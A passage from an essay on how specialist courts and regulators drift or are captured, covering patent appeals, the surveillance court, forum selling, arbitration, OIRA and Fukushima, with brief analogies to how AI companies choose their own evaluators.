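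A change in the mix of cases can hardly explain such a sudden jump in the validity rate. If owners of weak patents had settled more often, judges would have upheld a larger share of the remaining patents without changing any standard, but most of the cases that trial judges decided in 1982 must have begun before anyone knew how the new court would rule. Henry and Turner also found that owners appealed more often after losing on validity. That should have made the average appeal weaker, yet owners won a larger share of their appeals. Jury trials also spread too gradually to account for the jump. Lemley reports that the share of patent trials with a jury rose from about 8 percent in 1978 to more than 70 percent by 1995.

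The specialist court looks less exceptional over a longer period. Henry and Turner (2016), in *Across Five Eras*, studied decisions from 1929 to 2006 and found that the validity rate also fell sharply around 1939, when generalists heard nearly all patent appeals from trial courts. Rogerson (2025), in *Technological Change and the Evolution of Patent Rights*, discusses the theory that courts weaken patents when rapid technological progress produces too many overlapping claims. Technology may have influenced the general direction of patent law, but the timing of the 1980s change suggests that the new court caused it.

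The Federal Circuit has also moved against patent owners. Over the past two decades, it has made broad patents on families of chemicals almost impossible to obtain, and the Supreme Court approved that change 9–0 in *Amgen v. Sanofi*. Generalists therefore sometimes accept a specialist court's departure from earlier law. The injunction rule and the strict obviousness test are better evidence of drift than the overall rise in validity, because outside judges compared each with the wider law and found no good reason for the difference.

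### A secret court with one party

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also had no competing court in its field. It normally sits in secret with only the government's lawyers present, two further conditions for drift that patent law lacks.

The court became known for rarely rejecting applications. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected only 21 in the roughly 40 years before 2017, when it refused 26 in full and 50 in part. These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a rejection. The government first submits a proposed application, and if the court's response is discouraging, it can revise or withdraw the proposal before filing a final version. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counted 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025. The court approved all of them and modified eight. The courts' administrators also count proposals, including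 requests for physical searches, and reported the following totals for the same year.

| Result in 2025 | Proposed applications | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Granted without substantive change | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The court does more than approve applications as submitted. In 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported no full denials among 352 applications, but the judges modified or partly denied dozens of them. The office's examples of modifications include shortening the surveillance period and adding a duty to report back. But counting denials or modifications can't show whether the judges are interpreting the law correctly, because a court could revise a third of its applications and still apply the wrong legal standard to all of them.

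The program that collected Americans' telephone records was one such case. Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. From 2006, the surveillance court repeatedly approved orders under which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' calls in bulk every day, including the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, according to Midpage's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, a case summary. The government conceded that most of the records had no direct relevance to any investigation. According to Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful*, the government argued that all of them counted as relevant because the agency might someday search the collection and find something useful.

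An opposing party would have asked what this reading of Section 215 excluded, but nobody in a position to ask knew about it until June 2013, when The Guardian published an order to the phone company Verizon that Edward Snowden had leaked. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued over the program, and in May 2015 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorize it. Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's reading "unprecedented and unwarranted." In a passage that the ACLU quotes, he reasoned that the same logic would let the government collect everyone's financial records, medical records and email metadata.

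Generalist judges alone do not explain why the broad reading of "relevant" was rejected. The trial judge in the ACLU's case was a generalist who heard both sides in public, and he ruled for the government, which lost only on appeal. The surveillance court's judges also handled plenty of ordinary cases, yet they accepted the broad reading. They heard no opposing side, faced no public criticism and had no other courts working on the same question. An AI evaluator that shows its findings only to the company it has tested would lack these checks too, however varied its other work.

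Congress responded in June 2015 by banning bulk collection under this law. The House committee report, quoted by the national security blog emptywheel, says the ban should restore meaningful limits to "relevance," consistent with the Second Circuit's opinion. The surveillance court still let the NSA restart the program for a 180-day transition, as the ACLU recounts.

Judging by these two courts, concentrating cases in one court seems to matter more for drift than having specialist judges. The judges of both courts had varied work, but each court heard nearly all the cases on its own question. Two courts are too few to settle the matter, but they cast doubt on the idea that a varied workload is enough to prevent drift.

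### Clear to whom?

In a 2013 speech, Judge Diane Wood, then chief judge of a generalist appeals court in Chicago, proposed ending the Federal Circuit's monopoly on patent appeals. The losing side in a patent case could choose between the Federal Circuit and the regional appeals court. "Uniformity is great, but what if it's uniformly bad?" she asked, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Chief Judge Diane Wood's Keynote Address at SCIPR 2013*. Competition among courts would bring back percolation, in which several courts consider a legal question before it is settled.

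Her case for generalists is also about language. A specialist court can explain a ruling in terms that everyone in the field already accepts, which leaves people outside it to take the result on trust. Generalist judges need the lawyers to explain the dispute in ordinary terms, and they must write for readers who may know as little about the subject as they did. Their opinions are therefore more likely to make sense to the public, including people the rule affects who never helped to shape it.

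Patent lawyers mostly disliked the proposal. *In Defense of the Federal Circuit* (Reines, 2013) was a reply from a lawyer who often argued before the court and chaired its advisory council. Dreyfuss, who shares much of Wood's unease, also opposed the proposal. A company deciding whether to build a product needs to know whether someone else's patent blocks it, and a clear national rule can help it more than several thoughtful regional ones. Dreyfuss quotes procedure scholars who called percolation "a euphemism for incoherence." She wanted to keep the single court and bring in other views by giving more weight to the Patent Office and to trial judges with patent experience.

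The two sides have different readers in mind. An experienced patent lawyer could have predicted the result in the leaf-bag case, but most other people would have found it baffling. Specialists are more likely to notice that a rule is easy to apply than that it is hard to justify.

The Federal Circuit has also produced less uniformity than its defenders suggest. Atkinson and colleagues estimate that the gap between the regions most and least favorable to patent owners fell from 52 points to 25 under the court, but they call the evidence for greater uniformity weak. They found that patent owners stopped choosing courts by how often they upheld patents after 1977, five years before the Federal Circuit opened.

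Predictability does not require rigid rules either. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court, a generalist court, set a notoriously vague test for deciding when an invention is too abstract to patent. Specialists then made the test predictable by applying it repeatedly. Lemley reports that after more than 1,000 decisions, patent lawyers can guess the likely result in a minute or less, and that the Federal Circuit affirms about 85 percent of trial judges' rulings on the question.

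### What made drift visible and correctable

The Federal Circuit published its reasons, so anyone could compare its injunction rule with the rule in copyright cases. Companies such as eBay and KSR also had enough at stake to take their objections to the Supreme Court. The surveillance court did not publicly explain its reading of "relevant", so outsiders could not challenge its reasoning, and the correction came only after a leak. Congress has since made some of the court's work easier to follow. The 2015 law requires the yearly counts in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, and the court can now call on outside advisers.

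Regional courts could also no longer alert the Supreme Court to problems in patent law by disagreeing, so others had to. The Federal Trade Commission and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published criticisms, and Kennedy cited the commission's 2003 report in his *eBay* opinion. Dreyfuss had predicted in 1990 that the Supreme Court would pay less attention to a field with its own court. It did for a while, but in the first two decades of this century it decided more patent cases than in the previous three decades combined.

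Congress was a less reliable check. After the Federal Circuit allowed patents on business methods in 1998, Congress protected people who were already using such methods but did not say whether the methods should be patentable. When the Supreme Court tried to limit these patents in 2010, Justice Antonin Scalia treated that partial fix as a sign that Congress approved of the patents.

Correction took about two decades in patent law, and it worked better for some rules than for others. Trial judges have granted far fewer injunctions since *eBay*, especially to companies that make no products. The effect of *KSR* is less certain. Randall Rader, a later chief judge of the Federal Circuit, maintained that it had changed nothing, although Lemley thinks it made obviousness easier to prove. The overall validity rate has stayed near 55 percent, compared with 36 percent in the 1970s, but owners of weak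 patents may have responded to the ruling by suing less often, which would hide some of its effect.

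## How do repeat players capture a specialist court?

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained how some parties can keep winning in court even when the judges are impartial. He divided litigants into "one-shotters," who rarely go to court, and "repeat players," who go often and expect to return. Someone hurt in a car crash is usually a one-shotter, while the other driver's insurance company is a repeat player. The insurer has lawyers who do little besides handle such claims, knows how the local judges run their courtrooms, and can keep its records in a form that will help in the next lawsuit. It can also risk losing one case to improve its chances in later ones. An injured driver should accept a good settlement offer whatever that does to the next driver's claim, but the insurer can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones likely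 to produce a helpful precedent, which Galanter called "playing for rules."

Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, describe Galanter's explanation of repeat players' advantage as essentially structural, meaning that it comes from the way the legal system works. Galanter was writing about ordinary trial courts, but Dreyfuss expected the advantage to be larger in a specialist court, where regular litigants can get to know every judge and all the peculiarities of the rules.

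Capturing a court requires some hold over the judge. An insurer that litigates to shape the rules does not have this merely by doing so, because the judge may still be impartial. A repeat player might gain a hold by influencing appointments, taking its cases to a court it likes, helping select the individual who decides, or having a personal or official tie to that person. The evidence for these four routes varies widely in quality.

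### Appointing the judges

An interest group that wants friendlier judges on the ordinary courts has to spread its money and effort across the country. It also has to compete with other groups, because the same judges will decide cases about crime, labor and taxes. Dreyfuss points out that neither obstacle exists when a court hears only the cases the group cares about. The richer or better organized side can concentrate on a handful of appointments that few others are watching.

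The usual example is the US Commerce Court. Congress created it in 1910 to hear challenges to orders of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated what railroads charged. The five judges soon gained a reputation for siding with the railroads, and the Supreme Court reversed several of their rulings against the commission. In January 1913, the Senate removed one of them, Robert Archbald, for seeking business deals from railroads that had cases before the court. Congress abolished the court later that year.

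The Commerce Court shows how quickly a narrow court can lose public trust, but it is weak evidence of capture through appointments. President William Howard Taft chose Martin Knapp to preside, and Knapp had been chairman of the commission whose orders the railroads were challenging. The dealings that most damaged the court's reputation took place after Archbald had joined it. Ginsburg and Wright admit that lobbying over such appointments is hard to document, and that applies here too. Dreyfuss's reasoning is sound, but little evidence supports it so far.

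### Choosing the court

The evidence is much better on what happens when one side can choose among courts. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) starts from the fact that the plaintiff normally decides where to sue. A judge who wants more cases of some kind therefore has to offer plaintiffs something they won't get elsewhere. Even if most judges have no interest in doing this, plaintiffs will take their cases to the few who do.

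Patent owners had an unusually wide choice of courts. Most companies they sued sold products nationwide, so until 2017 the owners could file in almost any federal district. As late as 2003, the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology center, was not among the ten busiest districts for patent cases. It received 11 percent of the country's patent suits in 2008 and 44 percent in the first half of 2015. Judge T. John Ward, who built up this caseload from the town of Marshall, said, "when I came to the bench, I sought out patent cases."

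Klerman and Reilly describe how judges in East Texas made their court attractive to patent owners, in part by limiting summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case before trial. Accused companies ask for summary judgment more often than patent owners do, and only 29 percent of the summary judgments granted in patent cases favor the owner, whereas owners win more than 60 percent of trials. In East Texas, patent litigants, unlike other litigants, had to ask permission in a five-page letter before requesting summary judgment. From 2000 to mid-2015, the district's judges granted it in 0.8 percent of the patent cases they resolved, compared with 3.7 percent in the rest of the country.

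Plaintiffs could also pick their judge. Most federal districts assign cases at random, but in East Texas the assignment depended on which town the plaintiff selected from a drop-down menu when filing. Under a 2009 order, Ward received every patent case filed in Marshall. Judges who didn't want patent cases could leave them to colleagues who did, so they had little reason to object to rules that attracted more.

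Klerman and Reilly acknowledge that each of these practices has an innocent explanation. A judge may believe in jury trials, and judges did not create local jurors' reputation for favoring patent owners. But a general belief in juries does not easily explain why the letter requirement applied only to patent cases.

In 2017, the Supreme Court limited where patent owners could sue, and filings in East Texas fell. The next year, the former patent lawyer Alan Albright became the only federal judge in Waco, in the Western District of Texas, where many technology companies have offices. *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* (Gugliuzza and Anderson, 2024) describes how he promoted his court at patent conferences and on law firm webcasts. He set fast schedules and seldom agreed to transfer cases. Patent owners filed five cases in Waco in the two years before his appointment and more than 2,000 in his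 first three years, nearly a quarter of the national total.

Federal judges have a fixed salary and a job for life, so it is not obvious why they would want this work. Gugliuzza and Anderson list several possible motives, including intellectual interest, fame, business for local lawyers and hotels, and a career after leaving the bench. Albright has since joined the law firm A&O Shearman, according to World IP Review's *‘Busiest’ US district patent judge swaps bench for private practice*. His move does not show what motivated him as a judge, and outsiders can rarely tell an innocent motive from a selfish one.

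Albright's trial record was surprisingly balanced. Patent owners won 11 of his first 21 jury trials, and Law360's *How Did Litigants Fare In Judge Albright's 55 Patent Trials?* reports a near-even split over his whole time on the bench. But most patent cases settle, and a company facing an expensive trial in a distant town may pay to end a weak case. Verdicts therefore don't reflect most of the advantage patent owners sought. The Federal Circuit objected to his pretrial rulings on where cases should be heard. Between October 2020 and the end of 2022, it overturned more than twenty of his refusals to transfer a case, using an emergency order that appeals courts rarely grant. All the other federal appeals courts together granted one such order about a case's location over roughly the same period.

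A crowded court can also harm people who have nothing to do with patents. *Forum Crowding* (Narechania, Kisch and Scoville 2024, cited by Gugliuzza and Anderson) found that judges in districts crowded with one kind of case move through their dockets faster and that higher courts reverse them more often.

### What random assignment changed

In July 2022, the chief judge of the Western District ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be randomly assigned among twelve judges. The immediate effect was modest. The district still received 20.1 percent of the country's patent suits in the following months, according to Bloomberg Tax's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized*. Judge Albright still received about half of the Waco cases because the court sent him those related to lawsuits he already had, according to RPX's *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent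 Cases*. A further order in 2024 required a good reason for moving a case to him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases*.

Albright's new patent cases eventually fell from more than 700 in 2022 to 124 in 2024, according to *Judge Gilstrap Again the King of Patent Litigation* (Curriden, 2025). But patent owners could file elsewhere. Rodney Gilstrap, Ward's successor in Marshall, received 795 new cases in 2024. New patent filings in the Eastern District reached 1,245 in 2025, nearly double the 2023 total, according to figures cited by the law firm Finnegan. David Counts, another West Texas judge, rose in the national rankings after adopting case rules similar to Albright's and was second in the third quarter of 2025, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Stayed on Top in Q3* (2025).

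Random assignment thus ended one judge's dominance, but the competition continued. Texas courts handled 40.4 percent of US patent litigation from 2023 through 2025 (Casady 2026, *Data Shows Texas Remains Center of Patent Litigation Universe*). Gugliuzza and Anderson want Congress to require random assignment among several judges in every federal district court, which would leave plaintiffs with much less to gain from choosing where to sue.

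### Competition for large bankruptcies

A large company filing for bankruptcy can often choose among several courts, and its managers and lawyers usually make the choice. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in *Courting Failure* (2005) that judges in Delaware, New York and elsewhere competed for these cases by giving managers and lawyers what they wanted. He and Sara Kalin had earlier found that public companies that had reorganized in Delaware and New York failed again more often than those that had reorganized elsewhere.

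Bankruptcy judges may feel this pressure more than other federal judges do. They serve renewable fourteen-year terms, so they have to think about reappointment, as Gugliuzza and Anderson note.

The obvious weakness in LoPucki's comparison is that companies chose their courts. Those that went to Delaware may have been in worse shape, or in more of a hurry, than those that stayed home. They may also have wanted an experienced judge. Iverson and colleagues found that experienced judges finish cases sooner and recover more for creditors, which suggests that this would have been sensible. Klerman and Reilly quote the legal scholar Todd Zywicki, who thinks competition among courts can be good or bad depending on the incentives of those involved. They reply that it is very likely to be bad when one side chooses the court alone. When two companies instead agree on a court in their contract, before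 any dispute arises, both want a fair and efficient one. New York attracted such cases by setting up a commercial division with expert judges and faster procedures.

### Selecting the arbitrator

Americans who open a brokerage account almost always agree to take disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge. The brokerage industry's own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), runs the system. Its computer draws a random list of arbitrators, usually ten for each seat on the panel. The customer and the firm each strike names they dislike and rank the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the seat. These rules treat both sides identically, so any bias must have another source.

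Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They first estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others working in the same place and period, after allowing for the type of claim, the product and the adviser's record. Facts about the case explained 19 percent of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrator's identity raised this to 55 percent, although some of that increase is noise. After correcting for this, they estimate that an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awards 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

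The researchers then compared arbitrators who appeared on the same random list, which removes differences between cases. In the 536 cases for which they had the full lists, arbitrators with below-average awards were about 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those with above-average awards. If customers and firms were equally well informed, each would strike the arbitrators who favored the other, and friendliness to the industry would not improve an arbitrator's chances of being chosen.

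Firms seem to gain this advantage through practice. Brokerages reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators, which would be pointless for a customer who brings only one claim. Customers who hired a lawyer from a bar group that specializes in these disputes got arbitrators whose typical awards were about 8 percentage points higher than those of the arbitrators for customers who represented themselves. Because this compares the arbitrators' typical awards rather than the results of the customers' own cases, the gap can't be explained simply by specialist lawyers taking stronger claims. A rule change also supports this explanation. Until 2007, each side could strike as many names as it liked. When FINRA limited strikes to four per list, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

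Arbitrators also have a financial reason to adapt. They earn roughly $1,200 to $2,900 from a typical case, but only if the parties select them. If firms can recognize which arbitrators are generous to customers and customers cannot, an arbitrator who wants more work should become slightly less generous than the others on the list. When all arbitrators do this, the whole pool comes to favor the industry, and even a well-informed customer has no neutral arbitrator to choose.

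Comparing arbitrators with one another can't reveal a shift in the entire pool, so Egan and colleagues built a mathematical model. In the model, each arbitrator has a personal view of the fair award but departs from it somewhat to win more work. The researchers estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by about $60,000. Firms' skill at striking names accounts for roughly 60 percent of this, and the shift in the pool accounts for the other 40 percent. The estimate for the shift is less certain because nobody can observe what arbitrators privately think is fair.

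In the model, some popular reforms would also backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay to attract better people would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would gain more from being selected. Giving each side more strikes would hurt customers, since firms would use the extra ones better.

Most of these arbitrators hear too few cases to count as specialists. The arbitrator in an average case had handled only 11 arbitrations in all. FINRA asks for five years of paid work of any kind and two years of college, and says its recruits include freelancers, retirees and stay-at-home parents. The firms are the specialists, because they take part in enough cases to learn which arbitrators favor them. An organization can therefore use part-time reviewers with other careers and still get biased decisions, if one side knows more about the reviewers than the other does and the reviewers want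 to be hired again.

### Personal and official ties

The clearest recent example of a personal tie between a judge and a repeat player comes from bankruptcy. From 2016, the federal bankruptcy court in Houston sent its large, complex cases to two judges, and companies from across the country began filing there. One of them, Judge David Jones, resigned in October 2023 after the public learned that he had been living with Elizabeth Freeman, a bankruptcy lawyer who had been a partner at Jackson Walker. Neither had disclosed the relationship. The firm regularly worked on cases in his court, and he had approved its fees. The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, later went to court to recover millions of dollars of those fees, and the firm has fought the claims.

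The arrangement in Houston meant that one conflict of interest could affect many of the country's largest bankruptcies. It may also have discouraged complaints, because a lawyer who needs to appear before the same judge next month takes a serious risk by accusing him of misconduct. The person who exposed the relationship was a shareholder who had lost money in one of the bankruptcies and had no practice in Jones's court to protect. A single scandal can't show that specialist judges are more likely to have conflicts, since generalist judges also have partners and friends.

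The immigration courts are formally tied to the government. Baum explains that immigration judges and the members of the appeals board above them work for the Justice Department, and that the attorney general appoints both and can override their decisions. The government is also a party to nearly every case, since about 98 percent of cases are attempts to remove someone from the country. It does not need to learn which judges favor it if a member of the same administration can appoint and remove them.

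Attorneys general have rarely needed to intervene in individual cases. According to a 2006 report that Baum cites, they had reviewed only 25 of the board's decisions in fifteen years. Changing who sits on the board is more efficient. Baum cites evidence that Attorney General John Ashcroft's Justice Department tried to shift the board's policies through selective removals, and a 2008 investigation by the department's own watchdogs into allegations of politicized hiring. Board members who have seen colleagues removed can tell what the department wants without a direct order.

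Despite this degree of control, immigration judges differ so much in how they decide asylum claims that scholars have compared the process to roulette, so individual judges clearly keep some freedom. They also have very little time. The courts received 327,735 cases in fiscal year 2009, more than 1,300 for each judge, and overwork can produce bad decisions without any pressure from superiors.

Generalist judges provide a limited outside check. The federal appeals courts can send a case back to the board but cannot grant someone the right to stay. They also hear only from people who lost, so overly generous decisions never reach them.

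### When experience works against the repeat player

Mark Lemley, Su Li and Jennifer Urban found in *Does Familiarity Breed Contempt Among Judges Deciding Patent Cases?* (2014) that federal trial judges who had handled more patent cases ruled against patent owners more often, mainly because they were more likely to find that the accused company had not infringed. This is evidence against the idea that long exposure to patent cases makes judges sympathetic to patent owners.

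This result is more striking because patent owners choose where to sue. They look for judges who will help them, and those judges become experienced because so many owners sue in their courts. That alone should have made experienced judges appear to favor owners. But a friendly court may also attract weak cases that would have no hope elsewhere, and judges who see many weak cases will rule against owners more often even if their views haven't changed. The study is therefore strong evidence that familiarity doesn't automatically produce sympathy, but it can't establish that experience made the judges more skeptical.

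Delaware is another counterexample. Its federal court has been among the three busiest for patent cases every year since at least 2008, though it has only four active judges. In 2022 its chief judge, Colm Connolly, began requiring plaintiffs to disclose whether outside investors were paying for their lawsuits, which many patent owners were reluctant to do. Gugliuzza and Anderson report that patent filings there fell by more than 30 percent in the next five months. Delaware receives many cases because so many companies are incorporated there, and its judges therefore did not have to please plaintiffs to get them.

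These results may arise because patent cases often have repeat players on both sides. Companies such as Apple, Samsung and Google face patent suits constantly, hire excellent lawyers, and care about the rules as much as any patent owner does. A judge who hears hundreds of cases learns both sides' tricks. Research on arbitration between unions and employers supports this explanation. Egan and colleagues cite studies that found little difference among arbitrators in those disputes, which is usually explained by each side knowing the arbitrators well enough to strike anyone who favors the other.

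But having repeat players on both sides was not enough in Texas. Samsung was sued in Marshall so often that it built an ice rink across from the courthouse, apparently to win over potential jurors, but it could not choose where patent owners filed. Comparing several settings suggests that the power to choose the court matters more than having repeat players on both sides.

| Setting | Repeat players | Who chooses the court or reviewer | Evidence of bias |
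|---|---|---|---|
| Union and employer arbitration | Both sides | Both, with similar knowledge | Little |
| Business contracts that name New York courts | Often both sides | Both, before any dispute | Little |
| Patent suits in Texas | Often both sides | The patent owner | Procedures that favor patent owners |
| Securities arbitration | The brokerage firm | Both, but the firm knows more | Lower awards for customers |
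| Immigration courts | The government | The government | Removals and hiring that raised doubts about independence |

These settings differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the best-documented bias appears where one side makes the choice alone or with much better information than the other. How specialized the reviewers are seems to matter less, because the securities arbitrators were mostly part-timers and Delaware's judges had more patent experience than almost anyone.

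An AI company that hires its own evaluator has more control over who judges it than a brokerage firm has in arbitration, where the customer can also strike names from the list of arbitrators. The company learns from each review which evaluators are strict and which are accommodating. Letting a second party help choose the evaluator would be an improvement only if that party knew the evaluators about as well as the company did.

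## Are generalist reviewers harder to capture?

Most of the arbitrators who came to favor brokerage firms had other careers, so varied work did not keep them neutral. But they needed the firms to pick them again. A government body with a broad mandate and a secure budget doesn't need to be picked by the companies it oversees, and several legal scholars think such a body is harder to capture than one that oversees a single industry.

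### The case for breadth

An agency that oversees only one industry tends to depend on that industry. If the industry shrinks, the agency loses work and influence, and its officials are left with skills that few other employers want. An agency that oversees twenty industries depends less on each, so it can more easily make decisions that one of them opposes. In 1992, the legal scholar Jonathan Macey connected capture to the breadth of an agency's work, and *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010) cites him in suggesting that broad jurisdiction can help an agency resist any one interest group.

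Overseeing many institutions protects an agency from capture only if its income is also secure. Barkow describes two federal banking regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, that were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised. Each supervised so many that no single one should have mattered much, but a bank could easily switch regulators and take its fees with it. The two offices competed for banks by overriding state consumer protection laws.

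A broad agency may also hear from industries that want opposite things. A limit on power plant emissions that hurts coal companies may help gas companies, and each side has the money to expose the other's exaggerations. Officials who heard only from coal companies would have to find the exaggerations themselves.

Overseeing many industries doesn't protect a regulator from capture when those industries agree. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972 to oversee about ten thousand products and more than a million producers and sellers. Toy makers and lawn mower makers are not rivals, and both have reasons to prefer fewer safety rules. The commission had to invite outsiders to draft its standards, which in theory let consumer groups take part, but drafting cost so much that industry groups did most of it. In its first five years the commission issued one safety standard,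 for swimming pool slides. Barkow blames its weakness mainly on lack of money. Its budget fell by 60 percent after inflation between 1975 and 1990. The commission's breadth didn't protect its budget either, because few of the companies it oversaw had any reason to lobby for a stronger commission.

The history of regulation offers some evidence that breadth makes capture harder. In 2010, the law professor Nicholas Bagley told a Senate subcommittee about an old theory that industries acquired regulation for their own benefit. He said the theory became much harder to defend after Congress passed health and safety laws that applied across the whole economy, such as the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Scholars replaced it with subtler theories, because industry groups were still far better organized than the public.

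Generalist bodies can also recruit more widely. An agency devoted to one industry needs people who know that industry, and many of them have worked there or hope to. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, describes a related problem in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023). Congress required the twelve leaders of a task force on computing resources for AI research to be technical experts, although the main question, whether high costs were keeping newcomers out, was one for economists. Their 104-page report explained in detail how to run a shared computing system but included only two paragraphs on whether there was a problem for it to solve. The example shows a narrow outlook more than capture, because that outlook came from the experts' technical backgrounds rather than from lobbying.

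As with specialist courts, the effect of a narrow remit is hard to separate from the aims of the politicians who chose it. Carrigan and Poole (2015) review research, including Macey's, on how lawmakers structure agencies to protect their policies from later governments.

### The White House's generalists

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), in the White House, is the US government's nearest equivalent to a generalist reviewer of regulation. Agencies send it their important draft rules on everything from air pollution to food labels. Its staff examine each rule's costs and benefits and collect objections from other agencies. OIRA had about 45 staff and reviewed hundreds of rules a year, according to Roll Call's *Regulatory oversight nominee made a career studying regulation* (2022).

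Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz defend generalist review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, published in The Regulatory Review. An interest group that often appears before a specialized agency can expect years of benefits from a good relationship. It gains less from the same effort at OIRA, where the rules that affect it are a small part of the work. OIRA also consults agencies with different outlooks, and cost-benefit analysis makes its staff consider effects on people who have no lobbyist. By tradition, presidents choose OIRA's head from people who know regulation well but have few ties to interest groups, often academics.

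OIRA's record is less reassuring. Rena Steinzor, Michael Patoka and James Goodwin counted its meetings with outsiders from 2001 to 2011 for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that says OIRA's review favors corporate interests. About 65 percent of the participants in 1,080 meetings represented regulated industries, and 12 percent represented public interest groups. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules made up about a tenth of those OIRA reviewed but were the subject of roughly two-fifths of the meetings. An industry that cares about one rule can therefore get a lot of attention from a generalist when it needs it, even without a long relationship.

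Meetings show who asked for a hearing, but they don't show whether those groups got what they wanted. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee looked at outcomes in a 2015 study of more than 1,500 rules. Rules were more likely to change during White House review when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. Business groups may have targeted rules that were already likely to change, so the study can't prove that their lobbying caused the changes.

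Delay can also benefit an industry that opposes a rule. An OIRA official said in 2009 that most reviews took about 28 days. By the first half of 2013 the average was 140 days, according to Curtis Copeland's report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure. Agency officials told him that the White House had held back some controversial rules before the 2012 election. A proposal to protect workers from silica dust, which scars the lungs, spent about two and a half years at OIRA, although the normal limit is 90 days.

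Cass Sunstein, who led OIRA from 2009 to 2012, thinks critics misunderstand its work. In *OIRA*, Sunstein (2013) says the office mainly gathers information from across the government and helps agencies settle their disagreements. He also points out that its staff meet with anyone who asks. That is a fair answer to the charge of favoritism, but the policy still favors groups that can afford to keep someone in Washington watching for the right time to ask for a meeting.

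The larger problem is that OIRA works for the president. Bagley and Revesz (2006), whose argument Barkow adopts, reason that a president is especially attentive to groups that can supply money and votes. An industry that can't win over a broad office's staff can therefore try to win over the president. In January 2010 the EPA proposed a much stricter limit on ozone, and in September 2011 the White House stopped it after an OIRA review (Bubb and Warren 2012). Business groups had campaigned against the limit. But a president facing reelection in a weak economy might have rejected it anyway, so the decision may not have been the result of capture.

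OIRA also reviews agencies' actions far more than their inaction. If a captured agency never proposes a rule, OIRA has no rule to review. OIRA can write a "prompt letter" urging an agency to act, but Barkow reports that it sent only 14 between 2001 and 2006. *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (Livermore and Revesz, 2013) proposes that OIRA also examine requests for new rules that agencies have rejected or ignored. Revesz, who had criticized OIRA in 2006, was by 2013 defending what it could become, and President Biden nominated him to run it in 2022.

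OIRA's staff of 45 cannot redo the science behind hundreds of rules, so these generalists have to rely on someone else's account of the evidence. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues in *A Place for Agency Expertise* that OIRA's interventions undercut expert peer review and make agencies' rules easier to capture. *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (Nou, 2013) explains how agencies can also exploit the office's limits, using the timing of a submission or the quality of its cost-benefit analysis to make review harder.

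### Rotating officials at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated it.

Like many Japanese civil servants, the agency's officials changed posts every few years. Rotation is a common defense against capture, because officials who soon move on have less time to become friendly with the companies they regulate. Rotation also meant that officials often left just as they were beginning to understand reactors, while TEPCO's engineers stayed.

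In 2012, an independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also found that the utilities knew so much more than the regulators that the normal relationship had reversed, and the utilities were shaping the rules they were supposed to follow.

In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body that set safety guidelines, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, which is what destroyed the reactors in 2011. It told the utilities that they did not need to, and then asked them to write a report explaining why.

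The inquiry found that since 2006 both the safety agency and TEPCO had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's buildings could knock out all its power. The agency did not order TEPCO to fix this. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 meters was possible, but it did not give the agency the results until four days before the accident. Better engineers at the agency would have been more likely to demand such a calculation or do their own.

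Japan's nuclear regulators had a motive to accept the utilities' reassurances, as well as too little knowledge to challenge them. The safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and its officials could expect to return to other parts of that ministry. Barkow warns against having one agency both promote and regulate an industry, and notes that the United States split its Atomic Energy Commission for this reason. After the accident, Japan tried to address both weaknesses by creating a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority, restricting its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, and later merging an organization of technical experts into it.

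### Boeing's employees as reviewers

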